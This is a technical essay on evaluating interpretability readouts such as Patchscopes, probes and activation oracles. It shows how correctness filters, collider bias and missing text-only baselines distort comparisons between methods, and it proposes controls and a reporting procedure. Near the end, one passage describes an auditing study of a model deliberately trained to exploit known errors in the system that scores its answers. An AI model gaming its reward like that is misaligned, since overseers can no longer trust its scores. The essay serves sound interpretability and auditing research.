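| First step | Second step | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Food to country | Largest city | 11 |
| Food to country | Capital | 10 |
| Food to country | Language | 9 |
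| Food to country | Currency | 3 |
| Product to company | Chief executive | 7 |
| Company to chief executive | Father | 4 |
| Person to father | Father | 1 |
| Person to father | Mother | 1 |

If Ghandeharioun and colleagues had required 15 datapoints for each combination, as they did for each task in the attribute-extraction experiment, they would have had to drop every question.

The Patchscope answered 23 of the 46 questions correctly (50%, with an interval from 36% to 64%), and an ordinary prompt answered 9 (19.57%, with an interval from 11% to 33%). Both methods had the same questions, so a better test uses only the questions that exactly one method got right. The published totals don't give the number of such questions, but they limit it. If the Patchscope got right all 9 questions that the ordinary prompt did, then only the Patchscope got the other 14 right, and $p$ is about 0.0001.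 If the two methods had no correct answers in common, the counts are 23 and 9, and $p$ is about 0.02. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, provided that the questions are independent.

The 46 questions aren't independent, because 33 of them start from a food. Each food can produce only one question about its country's largest city, so there are at least 11 foods, but the same food can also appear in questions about the capital, language and currency. Two questions about the same food can even have the same answer, since Rohweder and colleagues found that the capital is also the largest city for 9 of the 18 countries that appear in both relations. If the 33 questions came from 11 foods, and all the questions about a food succeeded or failed together, the 46 questions would count as only 24 independent ones. The confidence interval around 50% would then run from 31% to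 69%. Accepting an answer from any combination of layers also raises the Patchscope's score, and no confidence interval corrects for that.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also report an accuracy of 35.71% for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This can't be the fraction of 46 questions answered correctly, since 16 correct answers would give 34.78% and 17 would give 36.96%. Among totals up to 46, only 5 of 14, 10 of 28 and 15 of 42 give 35.71%. The baseline must have used a different set of questions, or the figure is an average over several runs. The interval runs from 23% to 51% for 15 of 42, and from 16% to 61% for 5 of 14. Both intervals include the Patchscope's 50%, so the experiment doesn't establish that patching works better than chain-of-thought prompting on these questions.

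## Comparing methods and models on filtered facts

A comparison of two readout methods on the same facts can still favour one of them if the rule that selected the facts works in nearly the same way as that method, as it does in *Patchscopes*. Comparisons between models have another problem, because a correctness filter selects a separate set of facts for each model.

### When the filter and the method share a prompt

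In *Patchscopes*, the filter and the readout use nearly the same prompt, and both check whether the answer appears in the next 20 tokens. For Japan's currency, GPT-J continues "The official currency of Japan" in the filter and "The official currency of x" in the readout, with an activation from a passage about Japan in place of "x". The main difference is that the readout supplies the country as an activation instead of a word.

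This difference disappears in an extreme case. Suppose a country's name is a single token, and the evaluator copies its vector before the first layer processes it. That vector depends only on the token, so inserting it at the same point in the target prompt has the same effect as typing the name. If GPT-J always picks the most likely next token, it will repeat its filter output, and the readout will score 100% on the facts that passed the filter and 0% on those that failed.

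In the real experiment, unlike this case, each activation has passed through at least one layer and comes from a passage with other words in it. For short names, the early layers probably come closest to the extreme case. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that the Patchscope consistently beat the probe in early layers and did at least as well in middle layers. Almost all its losses came in later layers. They suggest that early activations hold information that a linear probe can't decode, and that later ones shift towards predicting the next word. The similarity between the filter and the readout could also contribute to the Patchscope's advantage in early layers. This effect should be smaller for names with several tokens, because the last token may not yet represent the whole name in those layers.

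The shared prompt also hides some of the Patchscope's failures. If "The official currency of" leads GPT-J to write about exchange rates without naming the currency, the fact fails the filter, and the evaluator never tests the Patchscope on it. A full evaluation would count this as a failure, because the prompt's wording is part of the method. The same applies when GPT-J names the currency only after 20 tokens or uses a name that the benchmark doesn't list. A probe has no prompt and writes no text, so it doesn't benefit from this, and it might have succeeded on some of the discarded facts.

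The filter also removes training examples, which only the probe needs. The currency relation has 30 facts, of which GPT-J gets about 19 right. With three-fold cross-validation, filtering reduces the probe's training set from 20 countries to about 13. An evaluator could train the probe on all the facts and test it only on the ones GPT-J gets right, but some training labels would contradict what the model has learned.

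This doesn't show that the filter produced the Patchscope's lead. Testing that would require rerunning the comparison on the discarded facts, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues report results only for facts that passed the filter. The probe might fall even further behind the Patchscope on the discarded facts. In relations where every subject has a different answer, the probe scores zero with or without the filter. The filter is more likely to affect the ranking in relations where many subjects share an answer, such as athletes' positions.

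### How a ranking can reverse

The invented example below shows how a filter could change which method scores higher. Method A resembles a patching readout that shares its prompt with the filter, and method B resembles a probe. Of the 1,000 facts in the list, 480 pass the filter.

| Facts | Number | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the filter | 480 | 360 (75%) | 336 (70%) |
| Fail the filter | 520 | 104 (20%) | 208 (40%) |
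| All | 1,000 | 464 (46.4%) | 544 (54.4%) |

Method A is 5 points more accurate than method B on the filtered facts but 8 points less accurate on the full list. Both results are correct, but the first compares the methods only on facts the model gets right.

The filtered scores show which method more often recovers an answer that the model gives when prompted, which is useful to a researcher who wants to trace how the model produces its correct answers. The scores on all facts show which method more often returns the correct answer overall. They matter more to someone who will use the readout without knowing which facts the model can state.

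Neither comparison shows which method recovers more of the facts the model encodes, because some of method B's 208 successes on the discarded facts may be guesses.

A general condition shows when the ranking reverses. Let $c$ be the coverage, $d_{\text{pass}}$ the lead of method A on facts that pass, and $d_{\text{fail}}$ the lead of method B on facts that fail. Method B is ahead on the full list if

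$$(1-c)\,d_{\text{fail}} > c\,d_{\text{pass}}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad d_{\text{fail}} > \frac{c}{1-c}\,d_{\text{pass}}.$$

In the example, method B needs to lead by more than $0.48/0.52 \times 5 \approx 4.6$ points on the discarded facts, and it leads by 20.

The same condition gives a rough idea of how robust the *Patchscopes* results are. Averaged by fact, the Patchscope leads the probe by about 5 points on the 12 tasks in the main table, and the filter kept a little over half of the original facts in those relations. The probe would therefore be more accurate on the full list if it led by about 5 or 6 points on the discarded facts.

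The ranking could also change in the Patchscope's favour on athletes' positions, where the probe leads by 75.9% to 72.2% on the filtered facts. GPT-J gives the right position for only about a quarter of the athletes in the test by Hernandez and colleagues. If the filter in *Patchscopes* kept a similar share, a lead of just over 1 point on the discarded athletes would put the Patchscope ahead overall. These calculations hold the filtered scores fixed, but the probe's score could change if it were trained on more facts.

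### Collider bias

The reversal above happens because the filter keeps facts that suit one method. Filtering can also introduce collider bias, which distorts comparisons between kinds of facts, such as those about popular and obscure subjects.

A collider is something with two or more causes. If a researcher looks only at cases where it occurred, its causes can seem related even when they are not. *Endogenous Selection Bias* (Elwert and Winship, 2014) illustrates this with Hollywood actors. If talent and beauty are unrelated in the general population, and either can make an actor successful, then successful actors with little talent will tend to be beautiful, because something other than talent must explain their success.

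Passing a correctness filter is a collider too, because a model can give the right answer by recalling it or by guessing:

> popular subject → model stores the fact → **fact passes the filter** ← answer is easy to guess

Obscure facts are less likely to be stored in the model's parameters, so those that pass the filter are more likely to have answers that are easy to guess. Suppose a list has 500 facts about popular subjects and 500 about obscure ones, and half the answers in each group are easy to guess. The model stores 80% of the popular facts and 20% of the obscure ones, regardless of whether the answer is easy to guess. A fact passes the filter if the model has stored it or if its answer is easy to guess. A readout recovers 80% of the easily guessed answers, 50% of the other stored facts, and nothing else.

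| Subjects | Facts | Pass the filter | Accuracy on passing facts | Accuracy on all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 500 | 450 | 67% | 60% |
| Obscure | 500 | 300 | 75% | 45% |

The readout seems to work better for obscure subjects on the filtered facts, but it works better for popular subjects on the full list. The filter discards 50 popular facts and 200 obscure ones, and the readout fails on all of them. Among the remaining facts, 250 of the 300 obscure ones are easy to guess, compared with 250 of the 450 popular ones.

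Collecting more facts of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias. An evaluator could reduce it by comparing popular and obscure facts whose answers are about equally easy to guess, or by also scoring the discarded facts.

### Giving each model its own facts

Researchers usually apply the filter to each model separately. Hernandez and colleagues do this for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and the sets differ greatly in size. Of the 994 facts about people's mothers, about 84 pass for GPT-2 XL, 183 for GPT-J and 613 for LLaMA-13B. Many of their other LLaMA-13B counts look capped at 200. If so, those counts partly reflect how many facts the researchers kept and can't be used to calculate pass rates.

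When each model is tested only on the facts it gets right, a readout can score lower on a stronger model because that model's set includes harder facts. Suppose a small model gets 80 facts right and a large one gets 600 right, including the same 80. A readout recovers 56 of the small model's 80 facts, or 70%. On the large model, it recovers 72 of those 80 but only 288 of the other 520, for a total of 360 out of 600, or 60%. The readout seems to work better on the small model, but on the 80 facts both models get right, it scores 90% on the large model and 70% on the small one.

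The obvious alternative is to score every model on the facts that pass for all of them. This removes differences in the choice of facts, but it has several costs:

- **Few facts remain.** For people's mothers, the three models can have at most 84 facts in common. If passing for one model were unrelated to passing for another, they would share only about 10. The true overlap is probably larger, because all three models are likely to know the most famous families.
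- **The weakest model has the most influence.** An evaluator who uses only the common facts never tests the readout on most of what LLaMA-13B knows.
- **The remaining facts are unusual.** A fact that every model gets right is more likely to be famous or easy to guess.
- **Old scores can change.** If the evaluator adds a weaker model, the common set shrinks, and every earlier score needs recalculating.

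The better set depends on the question. Model-specific sets show how well a readout recovers the facts each model can state. A common set shows whether the same facts are easier to read out of one model than another. Researchers can report both without running the readout again, because each model's own set already contains the common facts. They can also report the larger model's additional facts separately, as with the 520 above.

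Even on a common set of facts, one model may recall a fact that another guesses correctly, and the filter doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Another option is to choose the subjects in advance and not filter by model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this when they tested descriptions of 200 popular and 200 unpopular entities. For Vicuna, inserting activations from the 7-billion-parameter model into the 13-billion-parameter one generally gave better descriptions than inserting them back into the smaller model. In the Pythia family, the smaller model produced better descriptions than the larger one. Every model was tested on the same names, so differences in the choice of entities can't explain these results. But a poor description could mean either that the readout failed or that the model contained little information about the entity.

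### Wrong answers in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on common tasks and models and ranks them on public leaderboards. Only one of its two tracks has a stated rule for discarding examples that a model gets wrong.

The causal variable localization track tests methods that find a specific concept in a model's activations, such as the country a city belongs to. The evaluator runs the model on an original input and an altered one, then overwrites the part of the original run's activations that the method identified, using the values from the altered run. If the original question asks for the country of Paris and the altered input is about Tokyo, the model should now answer "Japan". For most tasks, the score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer. Mueller and colleagues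 discard every example where the model answers the original input or any of the altered inputs incorrectly.

The circuit localization track tests methods that find the components and connections a model needs for a task. Mueller and colleagues describe no filter on individual examples for this track. A filter is less necessary because the scores compare a reduced version of the model with the full model. One of the two main scores is best when the reduced version prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does, so the full model doesn't have to be right.

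Both tracks also leave out some whole tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. It reports that both the competition and the original study focus on combinations of model and task with an accuracy of at least 75%. The published results don't follow this rule strictly. For example, they include causal variable results for Gemma 2 2B on addition, although it answers only 65% of the additions correctly.

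The results include Llama 3.1 8B on a task where it must supply the right name to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". It produces the right name 71% of the time when it can generate any text, but always picks the right one when choosing between the two names. Whether it meets the 75% threshold therefore depends on which measure of accuracy the evaluator uses.

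The choice of tasks can affect rankings because no circuit method is best on every task. Mueller and colleagues compared a method that rates individual neurons with one that rates connections, using one of the two main scores, where higher is better. For Gemma, the neuron method scored higher on multiple-choice questions (2.03 to 1.55) and lower on the task about names (1.54 to 3.70). Leaving out a task can therefore narrow or widen the gap between two methods' averages.

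In the causal variable track, the filter removes many more examples for some models than for others. One task has simple multiple-choice questions, such as what colour a box is when the prompt has already stated the colour. The altered versions move the correct answer to another position, replace the letters A to D with random letters, or do both. Mueller and colleagues report each model's accuracy on each version, and the public test set has 50 questions. If the filter applies to each pair of an original and an altered question, the following numbers of pairs remain.

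| Model | Answer moved | Letters replaced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 to 46 | 41 to 45 | 45 or 46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50 | 35 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 50 | 26 | 30 |

Llama's numbers are ranges because it gets some of the original questions wrong, and the published accuracies don't show whether it also gets their altered versions wrong. Qwen answers every original question correctly but often fails when the letters change, so the filter removes almost half of those pairs. A method's scores on Qwen and Llama therefore come from different sets of questions, although all methods are scored on the same pairs for any one model.

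Mueller and colleagues don't report a ranking without the filter, but we can use the reversal condition to estimate how much it could change. They found that distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations by training on the expected answers, was generally the best method. When locating the answer letter in Gemma, it averaged 95%, compared with 89% for a method that selects individual dimensions of the activation. About 81% of Gemma's pairs survive the filter. If the 6-point lead is similar for all three kinds of alteration, the dimension-selecting method would need to lead by about 26 points on the discarded pairs to do better overall. This seems unlikely, since both methods work on the same activations and neither uses a prompt of its own that matches the filter.

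Small differences between methods are less reliable. Mueller and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. They concluded that these features were no better than the activation's ordinary dimensions. In the test of finding where Gemma represents a city's country, the ordinary dimensions scored 50% and the autoencoder features 48%. A modest difference on the discarded examples could reverse that order.

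The filter also removes examples that could reveal whether a method has found the model's knowledge or learned the task from its own training data. Arad and colleagues raise this concern about a flexible, non-linear method that outperformed distributed alignment search in the competition, since such methods may find features that the model doesn't contain. Suppose a model places a Hungarian city in Austria. Copying the model's own representation of the country should make it answer "Austria", but a method that has learned the correct countries could make it answer "Hungary". The model answers correctly on all the examples that remain after filtering, so both methods would get the same score. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the track to explain cases where models fail, which would allow a test for this difference.

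## Checking whether a readout uses the activations or only the input text

A correctness filter keeps facts that the model can recall when it sees the subject's name. This makes a patching readout hard to interpret, because the model that receives the activation can usually recall the same facts as the model that produced it. Suppose an evaluator copies an activation from a passage about Japan into "The official currency of x", and the receiving model writes "yen". The activation may have contained the currency, or it may have contained only the country's identity and the receiving model supplied the currency from its own parameters, as it did when the fact passed the filter.

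Under this name-only explanation, the reading model recovers the subject from the activation and then answers the question about it. Let $r$ be the share of facts for which it recovers the subject, and $k$ the share of those facts for which it then answers correctly. Ignoring lucky guesses, the expected accuracy is $rk$. If the same model produces and reads the activations, and the filter uses nearly the same prompt as the readout, $k$ is close to 1 on the filtered facts, so the expected accuracy is about $r$. A score of 56% could then mean that the model recovers the subject 56% of the time, even if the activations contain nothing about currencies or sports.

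Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. By that definition, no fact that passes a correctness filter is privileged, because the model has already stated it in response to a prompt.

### Answering from the text alone

The simplest check is a text-only baseline, which gives a model the input text and the question but no activations. Li and colleagues ran one on six of the *Patchscopes* tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. They compared it with a Patchscope and with latent interpretation tuning (LIT), the training method behind LatentQA. The reading model was always the same as the studied model, apart from LIT's extra training.

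| Relation | Llama 3, text only | Llama 3, LIT | Ministral, text only | Ministral, LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 82% | 79% | 85% | 77% |
| Food and country | 58% | 45% | 45% | 48% |
| Athlete and position | 59% | 66% | 57% | 59% |
| Athlete and sport | 76% | 84% | 83% | 78% |
| Product and company | 67% | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| Star and constellation | 43% | 41% | 67% | 39% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 68% | 61% |

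The Patchscope averaged 38% for Llama 3 and 27% for Ministral, even though an answer from any target layer could count. The text-only scores are probably too low because of the 20-token limit.

LIT beat the text-only baseline on both athlete tasks with Llama 3, by 7 and 8 points. Li and colleagues found these differences statistically significant, but their test treats examples as independent even though some share a subject. On foods, LIT lost to the baseline by 13 points.

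These results show that a model can do well on the benchmark without activations, so a high score is not evidence of privileged information. They don't show that the Patchscope or LIT ignored the activations, because neither method receives the input text. Anything either method reports about a particular subject has to come through the activations or be a guess.

The original *Patchscopes* experiment kept only the facts that GPT-J answered correctly from text alone. GPT-J's text-only accuracy on those facts is therefore 100%, so no readout could have scored higher.

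Li and colleagues also tested how much the question affects the answer. They took activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and added a false suggestion to the reading model's prompt. LIT corrected the currency to the New Zealand dollar when the prompt tentatively suggested the forint, but agreed when the prompt insisted on the shekel. The activations were the same both times, so the difference in accuracy came from the wording of the question.

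### Reconstructing the text from activations

The name-only explanation holds only if the activations preserve enough of the input for a model to answer from it. Li and colleagues tested this by training separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then applied these inversion models to the benchmark texts and gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3 only the reconstructed text and the question.

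Reconstructions from the activations of all tokens were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text. Answers based on them averaged 64%, the same as LIT and as answers from the original text. LIT's entire score on this benchmark could therefore have come from recovering the input.

Reconstruction from a single activation, which is all a Patchscope receives, was much less accurate. The better inversion model scored 13 on BLEU, and answers based on its reconstructions averaged about 31% accuracy, below the Patchscope's 38% with any target layer but well above its score with one fixed layer. The reconstructions did better than the any-layer Patchscope on currencies, foods and products, but much worse on athletes' sports (49% against 73%), positions (21% against 41%) and constellations (5% against 28%).

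The gap on those three relations has several possible explanations: the Patchscope had many attempts per fact, a better inversion model might have recovered more of the text, and the activation may have contained the attribute itself. The experiment shows that the input is enough to explain LIT's scores and much of the Patchscope's, but not that either method works by reconstructing the input.

Inversion also doesn't cleanly separate the text from the model's knowledge. One input mentioned a team moving into Pizza Hut Park, and the reconstruction replaced it with the Emirates Stadium. Both are soccer stadiums, but nothing in the words "Pizza Hut Park" indicates that. The studied model may have added this knowledge, so that the activation represented the kind of place more clearly than its name. Li and colleagues consider such additions unlikely to matter, because they trained the inversion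 models to reproduce the text exactly. One example can't settle this, especially since another of their inversion models reconstructed the same stadium as the Toyota Center, a basketball arena.

### Giving the two models different knowledge

A more direct test uses facts that only the studied model, not the reading model, was trained on. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people with six attributes each, such as country and favourite sport. They fine-tuned only the studied model on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. They took activations from the prompt "My name is" followed by the person's name.

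The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit stereotypes about the name. In the shuffled version, the attributes are reassigned among the people, and in the fantasy version, both the names and the attributes are invented. The table shows average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama 3.

| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscope | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 15% | 23% | 33% |
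| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, Zephyrball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both readouts beat the text-only baseline on the original version, but results on the shuffled version show that this isn't evidence of privileged information. When LIT read activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, in 3% of cases it gave the country that model had learned, and in 94% it gave the stereotypical country. Most of the Patchscope's 12% came from sports and board games, where a text-only model given as many attempts scored almost as well.

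Both readouts scored zero on the fantasy version, which is the most striking result. When prompted, the fine-tuned model recalled 50% to 92% of the answers, depending on the attribute. A correctness filter would therefore have kept many of these facts, and both readouts would still have scored zero on them.

These zeros don't prove that the answers were in the activations and the readouts missed them. "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't ask about sport, so the model may not have retrieved "Zephyrball". The reading model would also have had to produce a word it had never seen.

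A probe provides some evidence about what the activations held. Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten answers per attribute, and trained a probe on 160 of the people. Its accuracy on the other 40 averaged 25%. Random guessing among ten equally common answers would give 10%, but with only 40 test people, the standard error for each attribute is about 7 points. Li and colleagues also don't report how accurate it would be to always choose the most common answer.

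Li and colleagues also trained the reading model on the 160 people. On the remaining people, the Patchscope now averaged 35% and LIT 24%. But when they took activations from an ordinary Llama 3, which had not been trained on the fantasy world, the scores were 37% and 27%. If the readouts had come from the studied model's knowledge, these scores should have been close to zero. They conclude that the reading model used its own knowledge. Guessing from a short list of answers may also have contributed, particularly for the Patchscope, which had many attempts.

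In a further experiment, Li and colleagues did find information passing from one model to the other. The studied model had learned the shuffled facts, and the reading model had learned the original ones. They gave the studied model a description of a person without the name, ending in "Their name is", and patched its last activation into a prompt asking the reading model for the name. The reading model never produced the full name, but with activations from the last layers it produced part of it in up to 14% of cases. That part probably came from the activation, since the studied model was about to write the first name. When both models had learned the shuffled facts, the reading model produced the full name in 15% to 19% of cases.

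Readout methods don't yet transfer well to a reading model from another family, which might otherwise be an easier way to separate the two models' knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, LIT averaged only 8% on the six *Patchscopes* tasks. For a passage about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the country of origin. They caution that better training might improve these results.

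### Other controls and what they rule out

Other controls test other ways in which a readout could succeed without using what the model has computed.

| Control | What the evaluator does | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | Always returns the commonest object | A few answers cover most of the facts |
| Shuffled labels | Trains the probe after assigning objects to subjects at random | The probe has memorised subjects that also appear in the test set |
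| Input embeddings | Trains the probe on the name's token vectors before the first layer | The words in the name are enough |
| Randomly initialised model | Takes activations from an untrained copy of the network | The result doesn't depend on what the model learned in training |
| No activation | Asks the reading model the question without patching anything in | The question or the reading model supplies the answer |
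| Swapped activation | Patches in another subject's activation but keeps the original target | The answer doesn't depend on the subject |

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, which are based on shuffled labels, in 2019 to test how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorisation. If the evaluator keeps all passages about a subject together when splitting the data, accuracy on shuffled labels should fall to about what always guessing the most frequent answer would achieve. A much higher score means that the test does not measure performance on new subjects.

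The input-embedding control can overturn a conclusion even when the labels come from the activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. One set of labels measured how strongly a model held to a fact it knew when the prompt contradicted it, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The original study took successful predictions as a sign of introspection.

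Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the input embeddings of only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". On the labels for the known fact, the probe reached 50% for Llama 3 70B, versus 46% for the model's own predictions. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 57% and 48%. A predictor could therefore match the models without using anything they had computed.

A probe on input embeddings is a weaker control than a text-only model. A linear classifier may learn that Italian-sounding names go with Italy, but it can't recall that a particular athlete plays baseball. Beating the embedding control shows that the model's layers have made the answer easier to extract, but the answer may still be obvious from the text alone.

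A randomly initialised model also preserves information about its input. Its layers mix the token vectors arbitrarily, but different names still produce different activations, so a probe can learn to associate names with answers. This makes the untrained model a useful control for probes. It is less useful for a patching readout, which will probably score close to zero anyway, because there is no reason to expect a trained reading model to decode vectors from an untrained one.

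### What a recovered name still shows

A defender of patching readouts can reply that identifying the subject already tells us something about the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that moving an activation into a separate prompt keeps the rest of the source passage from influencing the output. If an activation from a passage about Japan leads to "yen" and one from a passage about Brazil leads to "real", the difference must come from the activations, and the text-only baseline doesn't contradict this.

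A text-only baseline also can't show where in the network a name becomes available, whereas the layer-by-layer descriptions of "Will Smith" did. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the same experiment produced descriptions of a country in the United Kingdom at the first two layers, a royal title at the fourth, and Diana herself at the sixth. The reading model supplied the details of Diana's life, but only once the activation identified her. So the conclusion about when the model combines the words of a name doesn't depend on which model supplied the biographical details.

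A readout method can score below a text-only baseline even when the activation contains the relevant information. The model computes every activation from the input text and its own parameters, so anyone who has both can reproduce it. The text-only baseline also receives the whole passage, while a Patchscope receives a single vector.

The attribute-extraction results therefore still support the main claim in *Patchscopes*, that a model can derive the answer from the activation. They also show that the method can answer questions about attributes without labelled training data.

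These results don't support the stronger claim that the activation of "Japan" already contains the information that its currency is the yen before the reading model's layers process it. The Patchscope's lead over the probe also doesn't show that activations contain more than a probe can detect, because this probe can only choose from a fixed list of answers. A probe adds little knowledge of its own, so its success on new subjects is better evidence that the activation represents the attribute, provided that the probe clearly beats the controls for guessing and for cues in the name.

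### Controls in tests of newer activation readers

Activation oracles and other recent readers also learn from text that surrounds the activations, so researchers have begun to test whether they do more than reconstruct that text. Karvonen and colleagues built a shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people. They trained each reader on activations from the original model, then applied it to a copy fine-tuned on the invented facts, which the reader had never learned. Training the reader raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14% for the open models. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

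These low scores are still evidence that some of the studied model's own knowledge reached the reader. A perfect reader might not score much higher, because the fine-tuned models themselves did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of questions about these people, though they answered more than 80% of the open versions correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested models that give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The activation reader named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the input text, so reconstructing the input would not have been enough to name it. However, prompting can still reveal a fact that is absent from the text. On one of the study's three kinds of secret, a method that only prompts the model did better than the activation reader.

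Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, kept the text the same and changed the model's internal state. They gave Qwen3 32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement. They found 54 short phrases that could appear in either case, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the reader only the activations of those words. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the reader classified complete and incomplete problems the same way, and it never identified what was missing. This result gives no evidence that the reader used more than the words themselves, though an incomplete problem might not leave a trace in the activations of such ordinary words.

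The same researchers asked about censored topics and found that the reader sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its training had apparently loosened the restrictions on what it would say, so its answers were not evidence about the studied model. But in a different test, the researchers shifted the model's activations slightly towards pirate speech, which barely changed the output text. The activation reader detected the shift, but a model reading only that text did not.

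In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) designed training data to discourage text reconstruction. A language model split the studied model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the studied model's activations on that text. Their benchmark has a similar aim, but it relies partly on language models as judges.

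Bauer and colleagues also found that how a reader compares with a text-only baseline depends on how many activations it receives. They tested whether readers could explain why Qwen3 8B was about to change course during a reasoning task. The original activation oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score beat a text-only baseline that had the full context. On another set of narrow tasks, their readers never outperformed simple linear probes, even after further training.

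In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their main accuracy tests. They use these tests to compare versions of their method, not to show that activations are necessary.

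Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing experiment depends less on the input text. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers. Descriptions of its activations mentioned these errors even for general prompts, and helped an auditing agent discover the cause of the behaviour. But the reader that produced the descriptions started as a copy of the same altered model, so its own parameters already contained some of this knowledge.

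The activations seem to have mattered, because readers trained on a later layer generated no text about the scoring errors as a general phenomenon. Starting the reader from the model before its hidden training, as in the PersonaQA test by Karvonen and colleagues, would give clearer evidence.

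## Designing a filter and reporting its effect

To measure a filter's effect, an evaluator has to make a few decisions before the experiment and also run the readout on the facts that failed the filter.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. Decide whether the study should measure accuracy on the facts that pass the filter, $P(R \mid S)$, on all the facts, $P(R)$, or on the facts the model encodes, $P(R \mid E)$. An evaluator can usually give $P(R \mid E)$ only as a range.
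2. Write filter prompts that no tested method uses. If a patching readout inserts activations into "The official currency of x", the filter can ask "What money do people in Japan pay with?" Choose the readout's own settings, such as its layer, on facts that won't count towards the score.
3. Ask about each fact in several wordings, sample several answers to each, and record the share that are right. Calderon and colleagues checked that their findings did not depend on the threshold of one half.
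4. Score complete answers, using a list of aliases or a language model as the judge. Let the judge set aside answers that it can't grade. In the same study, these made up less than 5% of answers, and judges based on two different models agreed on 98.2% of grades. Two judges can share the same errors, so a sample still needs human grading.
5. Keep the failed facts and run every readout and every baseline on them.
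6. Report coverage for each relation, along with the number of facts lost at each step and what they have in common. Rohweder and colleagues did this in a small test on 31 countries whose capital is not their largest city. Nine countries failed their filter, and for all nine the model had named the same city as both the capital and the largest city.
7. Show accuracy on the passed and failed facts side by side.

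Using several wordings of each question may be useful because a new wording could change whether a particular fact passes the filter. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions that closely followed the source text with more natural ones, and found no significant differences. But they compared the overall distribution of scores, so their result doesn't rule out changes for individual facts. Older and smaller models may also depend more on the wording.

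Repeated sampling isn't very expensive. Calderon and colleagues estimate that testing a frontier model on all ten questions about each of their 2,150 facts costs about $500, and a filter needs fewer questions.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has 1,000 facts from three relations and collects 16 answers for each fact, four to each of four wordings. A fact passes if more than half of its answers are right. The totals match those of method A in the earlier example of a reversed ranking.

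| Relation | Facts | Pass (coverage) | Read out, passed facts | Read out, failed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete and sport | 300 | 240 (80%) | 204 (85%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Company and headquarters | 300 | 150 (50%) | 105 (70%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| Person and mother | 400 | 90 (22.5%) | 51 (57%) | 35 of 310 (11%) |
| All | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 360 (75%) | 104 of 520 (20%) |

The evaluator can summarise this by writing, "The readout was right on 75% of the 480 facts that passed (95% interval 71% to 79%) and 20% of the 520 that failed (17% to 24%). Its accuracy on all 1,000 facts was 46.4%."

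The recorded pass rates also show how much the result depends on the threshold.

| Right answers out of 16 | Facts | Read out correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 32 (10%) |
| 1 to 8 | 200 | 72 (36%) |
| 9 to 15 | 180 | 117 (65%) |
| All 16 | 300 | 243 (81%) |

The same readout would have an accuracy of 81% under a filter that required all 16 answers to be right, and 64% under one that required at least one right answer. An evaluator needs to sample several answers per fact to produce this table.

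### Bounds on accuracy for encoded facts

The same counts limit what $P(R \mid E)$ can be. Assume for now that the model encodes all 480 facts that passed. The failed facts are a mixture of encoded and unencoded ones. Let $x$ be the number of failed facts that the model encodes and the readout recovers, and $y$ the number that the model encodes and the readout misses. Then

$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{360 + x}{480 + x + y}.$$

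The readout was right on 104 failed facts and wrong on 416, so $x$ is at most 104 and $y$ is at most 416. Raising $x$ increases the fraction and raising $y$ lowers it. The minimum therefore has $x = 0$ and $y = 416$, which means that every success on a failed fact was a lucky guess and every miss was a fact the model had stored:

$$\frac{360}{480 + 416} = \frac{360}{896} \approx 40\%.$$

The maximum has $x = 104$ and $y = 0$:

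$$\frac{360 + 104}{480 + 104} = \frac{464}{584} \approx 79\%.$$

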